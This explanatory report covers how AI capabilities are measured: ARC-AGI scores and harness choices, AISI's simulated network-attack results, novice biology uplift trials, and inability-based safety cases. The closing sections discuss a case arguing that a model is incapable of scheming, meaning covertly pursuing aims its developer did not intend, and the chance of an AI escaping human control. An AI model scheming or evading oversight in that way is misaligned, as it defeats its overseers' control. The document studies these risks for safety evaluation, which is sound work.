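Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that a small set of them could test general intelligence. AGI stands for *artificial general intelligence*, roughly an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Developers can prepare a model for a kind of question even if they can't see the test's questions, so he made the puzzles as hard to prepare for as possible. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the newest set, and people disagree about what that shows.

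### Learning quickly instead of knowing a lot

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system that is very good at any number of tasks but can do almost nothing new. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. A fair comparison must account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from those it practised.

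Suppose two people play a card game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after a thousand. By Chollet's definition, the one who needed ten rounds is more intelligent, unless she had already spent years on a similar game. An onlooker who doesn't know her history can't tell which player is more intelligent.

Chollet's answer was to use puzzles that nobody has practised and that require only what nearly everyone knows, such as that objects hold together and that shapes can be symmetrical. An ARC-AGI puzzle is supposed to be a good probe because other knowledge hardly helps, so the solver has to work out the rule on the spot. Dennett's judge took the opposite approach with the sentence about the committee and the demonstrators, which is a good probe because understanding it takes so much knowledge of the world.

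The definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The second criticism is more serious for a quick probe, because Chollet's definition covers a whole range of tasks, and the puzzles can't show whether people or machines that learn them quickly also learn other things quickly.

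### From coloured grids to games without instructions

In the original format, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second grid, cell by cell. In a simple puzzle, each first grid might contain several scattered shapes and each second grid only the largest. A single pair might also fit another rule, such as "keep the shape furthest to the left", so the solver has to find one that fits every pair.

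ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but used rules with several steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the original set and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In cd82, a target picture appears in the top left corner of the screen. The player can discover by trying the controls that one rotates a container and another pours paint. To win, she has to line up the container before pouring the paint, so that the result matches the picture. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 worked out both controls within six moves but never combined them. In another game, GPT-5.5 decided it might be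 playing the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

The designers took unusual care to make the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately unlike the public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models.

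A system's score depends on how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system completes the level in *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)², with a small allowance for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

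A system could therefore score 63 per cent by completing every level with 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and failing the others, so the score is not the share of games it wins. The score also depends on which baseline is used. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent. The foundation's revised paper uses roughly the median of the players who completed a level, and gives the same model 0.50 per cent.

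Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. This is the basis for ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, which doesn't mean that an ordinary person would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Similarly, each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people, but eWeek gives the human panel's average as 60 per cent.

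### How fast the scores rose

AI systems took much longer to do well on the first set than on the later ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, says that performance on the first set stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76 per cent at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at $20,000 per puzzle.

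| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Public reasoning models | below 10% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | above 90% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

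Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent in November. Each of these scores could come from either of the two harnesses used for GPT-6 Astra's two scores, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both.

### One model, two harnesses

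Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores come from the same private games. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes and discards the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record gets too long, replaces the older parts with a summary (*compaction*).

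A person playing under the Standard conditions would forget all her thoughts after every move and have to rely on her notes. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking. In that respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human testers' conditions.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness then also discarded the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games nearly tripled and it produced about a sixth as much text.

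| Model and games | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, private games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores come from different harnesses. But the headline goes too far. With the same kind of memory as Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent, and on easier games. In the Standard harness, which gave neither model that help, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the models.

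TNW's better evidence is that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Memory evidently mattered more in these games than how long the model thought before each move. The Standard results are also erratic. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort and 17.5 per cent with low effort. The score probably depends partly on how well the model keeps notes, since a little reasoning halved it.

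No harness, including these two, can measure the model alone. For the quick-probe argument, it matters whether the harness contains knowledge of the test. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Much of the success in that case was due to the researchers.

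Chollet draws the line in the same place. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that somebody made for the benchmark, but accepts general settings that are available to every customer, as long as testers report them along with the cost. By that standard, 99.9 per cent is a legitimate score for Astra with its usual memory. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same minimal help. (The comparison in The Decoder's headline has another flaw, since GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2 per cent from the private ones.)

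The choice of harness matters less when comparing Astra with ordinary people. If OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average tester is about right, even Astra's lower score of 62.7 per cent, on harder games, is higher.

### What a nearly perfect score shows

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning it had reached the top of the scale and the test could no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize largely agrees. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called the result a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published.

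Yet ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. This is consistent with what Chollet said in the spring. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the benchmark as an alarm for AGI, but reported him as saying that rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI, which is also ARC Prize's position now.

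ARC Prize's caution follows from its definition of AGI. Failing one game that people learn easily would refute a claim of AGI, but completing 55 games wouldn't prove it. By the rule of three, a system that completed all 55 might still fail up to about 5 per cent of similar games, and this estimate doesn't apply to other skills, such as teaching a class or running a laboratory.

TBPN Digest (2026), a newsletter, reports that ARC Prize has started work on a fourth version and plans a fifth, and that the field can declare AGI when no gaps are left to test. But designers can also stop finding gaps because they have run out of ideas, or because the remaining weaknesses don't fit into a puzzle that a program can score.

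OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but it reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). Anyone who calls Astra AGI in OpenAI's sense because of its ARC-AGI-3 score is assuming that success at the benchmark's games predicts success at most jobs. Evidence for that assumption would have to come from Astra's performance on those jobs.

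"As efficiently as a human" is ambiguous as well. ARC Prize measures efficiency only by counting actions, though it recognizes that time, computing power and data are also resources. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The count also begins only when the game starts, whereas Chollet's 2019 definition requires an allowance for earlier practice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra played in training, so it may have learned these games quickly or already had long practice on similar ones.

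### Poor probes or a new ability?

Models may do well on a version of the test because its puzzles never required general ability, or because the puzzles did require it and the models acquired it. Results on the next version that ARC Prize builds help to decide between these explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Some smaller models show a similar pattern in ARC Prize's table.

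| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Inkling 2 Small did well on the grid puzzles, but anyone who took this as a sign that it could handle unfamiliar problems would have badly overestimated how it would do on the games. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because squaring gives clumsy successes very low scores, and part comes from the harness, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results show. But even with its usual memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier games, so the grid puzzles were a poor test of general learning ability.

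A high score on ARC-AGI-1 was still a sign of a real new ability, but a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggests. Models that answered without first reasoning in steps did badly on it however large they became, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest such models still did badly in March 2026. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason before answering, and the same change made models much more useful for programming.

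Training on similar puzzles probably explains some of the later gains. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful attempts, repeating this millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two sets, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI files use these numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The model had clearly been exposed to ARC-AGI data before, though this doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score.

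For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence comes from a different set of games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 almost quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize credited to better reasoning. On Witness, it only tied with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

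Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that genre of game, which was possible because Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. If general reasoning had produced the whole gain, Opus 5 should also have pulled ahead on Witness. But the evidence comes from one person's benchmark and one model, and Ning can't see what Anthropic trained on. It also doesn't establish whether the same explanation applies to Astra, which scored twice as high in the Standard harness.

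Running Astra and its successors on Witness, or on other private games in unpublished formats, would cost little and help show whether their gains come from general ability or from practice at the genre. General ability should produce large gains there too, with performance falling only gradually as the rules become stranger, whereas practice should produce a sharp drop once the rules stop resembling the genre's. Only a developer can run the most decisive experiment, which is to train two copies of a model, one of them without any puzzle games, and compare their scores. If the copy trained without the games did almost as well, practice couldn't explain the result.

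High initial scores on ARC-AGI-4 would be informative, because developers will have had no chance to train on its format. Low scores would be harder to interpret. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so its designers may already expect current models to fail the new tasks. ARC Prize is also considering tests of open-ended innovation, which a model could fail even if it really can learn unfamiliar games. To test that ability, the designers would need to include some new games that they chose because people can learn them, regardless of how well AI systems play them.

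## From successful probes to a dangerous capability

A model that breaks into a simulated company network has proved that it can break into that network with the instructions, tools and computing budget it had. It is very unlikely to have succeeded by guessing, as it could on a multiple-choice question, because the break-in takes dozens of steps that depend on each other. If the testers have checked that the model didn't exploit a mistake in the simulation, one success refutes the claim that it can't do the task.

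People who worry about real attacks also need separate evidence on three questions: how often the model would succeed, on how many other networks, and whether it would succeed on a network that wasn't built for a test.

### Three runs out of ten

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

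| Model | Completed runs | 95 per cent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

A model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would complete three or more runs out of ten only about one time in 40. A model with a rate of 65 per cent would complete three or fewer about as rarely. Completing three runs out of ten is therefore reasonably compatible with any rate in between.

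The number of completed runs doubled between the two versions of Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence that the success rate doubled. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their totals would still differ by three or more completed runs about a quarter of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 84 runs at that price would cost about $7,000. A government could afford that to test a model that might attack companies, even if a newer model cost several times as much.

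The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, which adds to the evidence from the 3 and 6 that the newer version was better.

Counting steps gives more information than counting completed runs. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Since three runs reached all 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. The Decoder reports that by the time of AISI's July comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole attack.

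A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. With a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83 per cent. With a 7 per cent chance per attempt, it is still 30 per cent. These figures apply only if a failure doesn't stop the attacker from trying again. On a monitored network, the first failure could alert the defenders and end the attack.

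### From one network to others

More runs on The Last Ones would narrow the interval for that network but provide almost no evidence about others. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on a harder simulated network, but the 95 per cent interval for its success rate, 74 to 100 per cent, applies only to that network.

Simulations also don't always measure the ability they were designed to test. AISI designed Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was hardly evidence about its ability to attack that equipment.

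AISI names several differences between its simulations and real networks:

- The Last Ones is small, with about 20 machines, and the attack starts after somebody has already gained access.
- The network contains weaknesses that the builders put there.
- Nobody defends it, and it lacks defensive software that real networks often have.
- The model pays no penalty for doing things that would set off an alarm.

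AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, vulnerable and weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. AISI can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The conclusion generalizes from a couple of simulated networks to many real ones, but this is reasonable because the real systems it covers also lack most of the defences missing from the simulated ones.

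The test probably understated the model's ability because each run ended after 100 million *tokens*, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Models were still making progress as they approached that limit, and an attacker with more money could let the model continue. This may not offset the missing defences, though, because a bigger budget doesn't help an attacker whom the defenders have already shut out. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to future simulations, which would test the effect of defences directly.

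### Written biology tests and a laboratory trial

Testers can't ask a volunteer to make a dangerous pathogen, so much of the evidence about biological risk comes from written questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent by themselves.

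Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied how much language models help people with little biological training. They gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices did some of the work with several models and some with only the internet. On the virology test, they scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without. Across all eight benchmarks, accuracy was just over 17 per cent with models and about 5 per cent without, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

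The laboratory results were very different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. The novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, with equipment but no instruction beyond safety training and general training in using language models. Three core tasks together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

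| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (average score) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory (share who succeeded) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks (share who succeeded) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row includes only nine successes, five with the internet alone and four with models, but that is enough to rule out the effect many people had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. Their median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the group with models. If the true rate with models had been 27 per cent, a result as low as 4 out of 77 participants would happen about once in a million trials. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30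 and 40 per cent respectively.

The trial can't rule out a smaller effect. So few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could also have made success less likely. But people with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, which makes some benefit more likely than none. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, expresses only some confidence that there was no large effect.

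### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference between generations of models can't explain the gap. Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the task is already done in the written questions, because an expert has noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and described them in the right terms. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of this and then judge whether the model's answer is right. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

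People may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. In the written study, models working alone often beat novices who had models to help them, so the novices were evidently not using the models' full abilities. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, points out that such a trial measures the model and its users together, so it may understate what more practised users could achieve. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

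A newer analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the failure to the models. It draws on the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Of the 56 people with models whom the original trial counted as having requested the right materials, many had also requested wrong ones and later used those. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, which had made lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

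| Stage of the DNA task | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to use language models | 77 | – |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the people who could have succeeded at the bench, 41 per cent did, compared with the 21 per cent implied by the original count. If all 60 had used the right materials and method and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But choosing the materials and method requires no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

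The trial's result is therefore already out of date as an estimate of how much current models can help a novice. After seeing it, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of people with models to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts deserve little weight, given how wrong the first ones were. Written tests can't provide a current estimate either. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that many written tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. Those gains are a reason to expect models to help more in the laboratory than they did in 2025, but they don't show how much more.

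Even with current models, a repeat of the trial would leave out much of what a real attacker has to do. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry one project through from beginning to end. In other ways the participants were worse off than an attacker might be, because they were limited to eight weeks of four-hour sessions and could ask no one for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

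Some biosecurity specialists think that people rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the novices without a model learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard. But only 6.6 per cent of the same group completed all three tasks, so learning one basic skill is weak evidence that a novice can do the rest.

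### Chains of skills

The DNA task shows how a reasonable success rate at each stage can produce a low rate overall. No stage lost more than 59 per cent of the people who reached it, yet only 16 per cent of the original 77 succeeded. If a plan has *n* steps, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole plan succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 90 per cent per step, a ten-step plan succeeds 35 per cent of the time and a 32-step plan only 3 per cent. A tester who saw 90 per cent success on each separate step could therefore greatly overestimate what a system can do alone.

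The same formula explains how a small improvement can look like a sudden jump. A model that succeeds on about 96.3 per cent of steps will finish a 32-step attack 30 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds on about 98.4 per cent will finish it 60 per cent of the time. Tests of single steps would hardly distinguish between the two models.

AISI's results fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest isolated tasks on every attempt, but finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks but only the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the simulated network. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

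The formula depends on the steps being independent, which they rarely are. Suppose again that each of ten steps fails in 10 per cent of runs. The whole plan will succeed in 90 per cent of runs if the same runs fail at every step, but in none if every failure happens in a different run. Even exact success rates for single steps therefore can't determine the success rate of the whole plan.

A model may also detect a mistake and try again. If it gets a second, equally good attempt at each step, its success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 35 to 90 per cent. Single-attempt tests would then understate how dangerous the model is. Retrying helps only when a mistake is visible and harmless. In the laboratory trial, a novice who followed wrong advice could lose days before discovering the error.

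A person can also take over the steps that the model does badly. How much this helps depends on where the weaknesses are.

| Ten-step plan | Model alone | Person reliably does the weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every step | 35% | 39% |
| 100% on nine steps, 35% on one | 35% | 100% |
| 100% on nine steps, 0% on one | 0% | 100% |

The model in the last row would fail every test of the whole plan, but it would be extremely useful to someone who could do the one step it can't. A model that can do only one step may also be enough for someone who can do the other nine. So a test of whether a model can act alone can't show how dangerous it is when used by someone with the right skills.

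Morris and colleagues argue that a highly jagged system may be less likely to escape human control, because it still needs people to fill the gaps in its abilities. This is plausible when nobody wants to help the system do harm. But jaggedness protects much less against misuse, because a person who is trying to cause harm will fill any gaps they can.

The laboratory trial tested novices, who lacked most of the necessary skills. A model might make far more difference to a trained biologist who lacks only one of them. For this reason, METR calls in its post for trials with teams of experts, though it expects these trials to be much harder to run.

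Automated laboratories also need people to do some of the work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some equipment failures. The person making a request may need little expertise, but only because others have already supplied it. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous.

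### Does a rising floor give warning?

Morris and colleagues also suggest anticipating dangerous abilities by tracking both a model's *floor*, the general level of ability it doesn't fall below, and its *spikes*, the areas where it is unusually strong. They think a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely, because specialized abilities develop more easily on a strong general base. They add that catastrophic acts seldom depend on one narrow skill. Planning an attack with a pathogen, for example, would require both reasoning and specialist knowledge.

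When a model has to act alone, improving its weakest necessary skill can matter more than further improving its strongest. Suppose an act requires three skills, and a model's success rates are 90, 90 and 30 per cent. If they are independent, the model succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Raising the weakest rate to 60 per cent doubles this to 49 per cent, while making one of the strong skills perfect raises it only to 27 per cent.

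A rising floor can warn of a spike only if it comes first, and it may not. Recent progress in hacking is a partial test. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. Over the same period, by AISI's calculation, METR's time horizons for software tasks kept doubling about every four months. Someone who followed only the broader software measure would have expected models to get better at hacking, but would have had no warning that they were about to exceed the hacking trend.

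AISI's estimates for the newest models depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI doesn't know whether the jump marks a new trend. A software time horizon also doesn't measure a model's weakest abilities, since software is one of the things models do best. To test the argument properly, someone would have to measure those abilities in several generations of models and check whether dangerous strengths followed when the weakest abilities improved.

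There is little reason to expect a model's weak abilities to keep it from being dangerous. In October 2026, months after Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra was still far worse than people at answering questions about pictures and video clips. If the floor is a model's weakest ability, it was still low. But an attacker can break into a network with typed commands, without making visual judgments such as whether a car fits through a gap, so being bad at those judgments doesn't prevent a model from carrying out such an attack.

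Specialized systems are a clearer exception. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to help design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked. The article adds that a relatively small model can do this kind of work if its training data are good enough. Such a model has almost no general ability, so tracking its floor would give no warning. Skilled people still have to build and test what it designs, so the people around the model are again part of the danger.

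Morris and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn that anyone who tracks only the floor could be surprised by a spike, and they recommend tracking both. Their argument works better if the floor includes only the skills that a particular harmful act requires and that the people involved couldn't supply. A tester who wants early warning of attacks by a model acting alone should therefore track its weakest skill among those the attack requires. If she is worried about a skilled person using the model, she should track how well the model performs the skills such people most often lack, even if it does everything else badly.

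## From failed probes to the claim that a capability is absent

A model that fails to break into a test network may lack the skill, but it may also have had a broken tool, unclear instructions or too few attempts. Dennett drew no conclusion from failure for much the same reason. AI developers have to draw one, because before each release they must decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, and the usual evidence that it doesn't is a list of tasks it failed.

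### Four premises

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind such decisions step by step. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries use safety cases. The template's argument is based on *inability*, meaning that the system couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.

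In one example, the risk is that a model could help a technical person without security expertise find flaws in critical infrastructure software. The developer picks two sets of hacking exercises as proxy tasks and measures how well non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices do on them. It then tests whether the model raises a non-expert's results to the apprentice level. If the model doesn't, the developer concludes that it wouldn't give a non-expert that much help with a real attack either.

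This rule-out argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires a certain skill.
2. The proxy task is easier than the harm, so any system with enough skill to cause the harm would pass.
3. The system failed the proxy task even though the testers made a proper effort to bring out its best performance.
4. The result will hold until the next test.

Together the premises imply that the system can't cause the harm before the next test. This inference is logically valid, unlike the one from a few successes to a broad ability, so a critic has to dispute a premise. Goemans and colleagues use the term *defeater* for a reason why the evidence may not support a claim, and they want developers to list the defeaters of their own safety cases.

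### Harm without the supposed skill

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. It used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

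*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers looked for severe harms that had required no stealth and found two clear cases, each caused by a single bad change that got past ordinary checks. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

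DeepMind could reply that these two famous failures were accidents, while its claim was about deliberate harm. Companies also catch many bad changes, so two failures don't show that a saboteur would usually succeed. But this reply supports only the claim that harm is unlikely without great stealth, and DeepMind's argument depends on stealth being necessary. A saboteur could also make a change that looks like an ordinary mistake.

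If stealth isn't necessary, the safety case depends entirely on the model's lack of situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's sources show that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but don't show that severe harm requires a basic level of it. A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), uses an inability argument of the same form in a larger safety case. It lists harm by a model without situational awareness as a defeater, and its authors expect to drop the inability argument from future versions.

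The skills needed for cyberattacks are better understood, because there have been so many attacks. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing, at a minimum, whether a model can help with the least sophisticated ways of causing harm, since a model that can't is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. They accept that nobody can list the skills needed for new kinds of attack, so for those they rely on developers to monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary. That is reasonable for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

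### Failing the easier task

The assumption that the proxy task is easier than the harmful one usually comes from experience with people. Someone who can't open a padlock almost certainly can't open a bank vault. But many models that could solve hard mathematics problems told a man who wanted to wash his car to walk to the car wash, so a model's failure on an easy task is much weaker evidence than a person's that it would fail a harder one.

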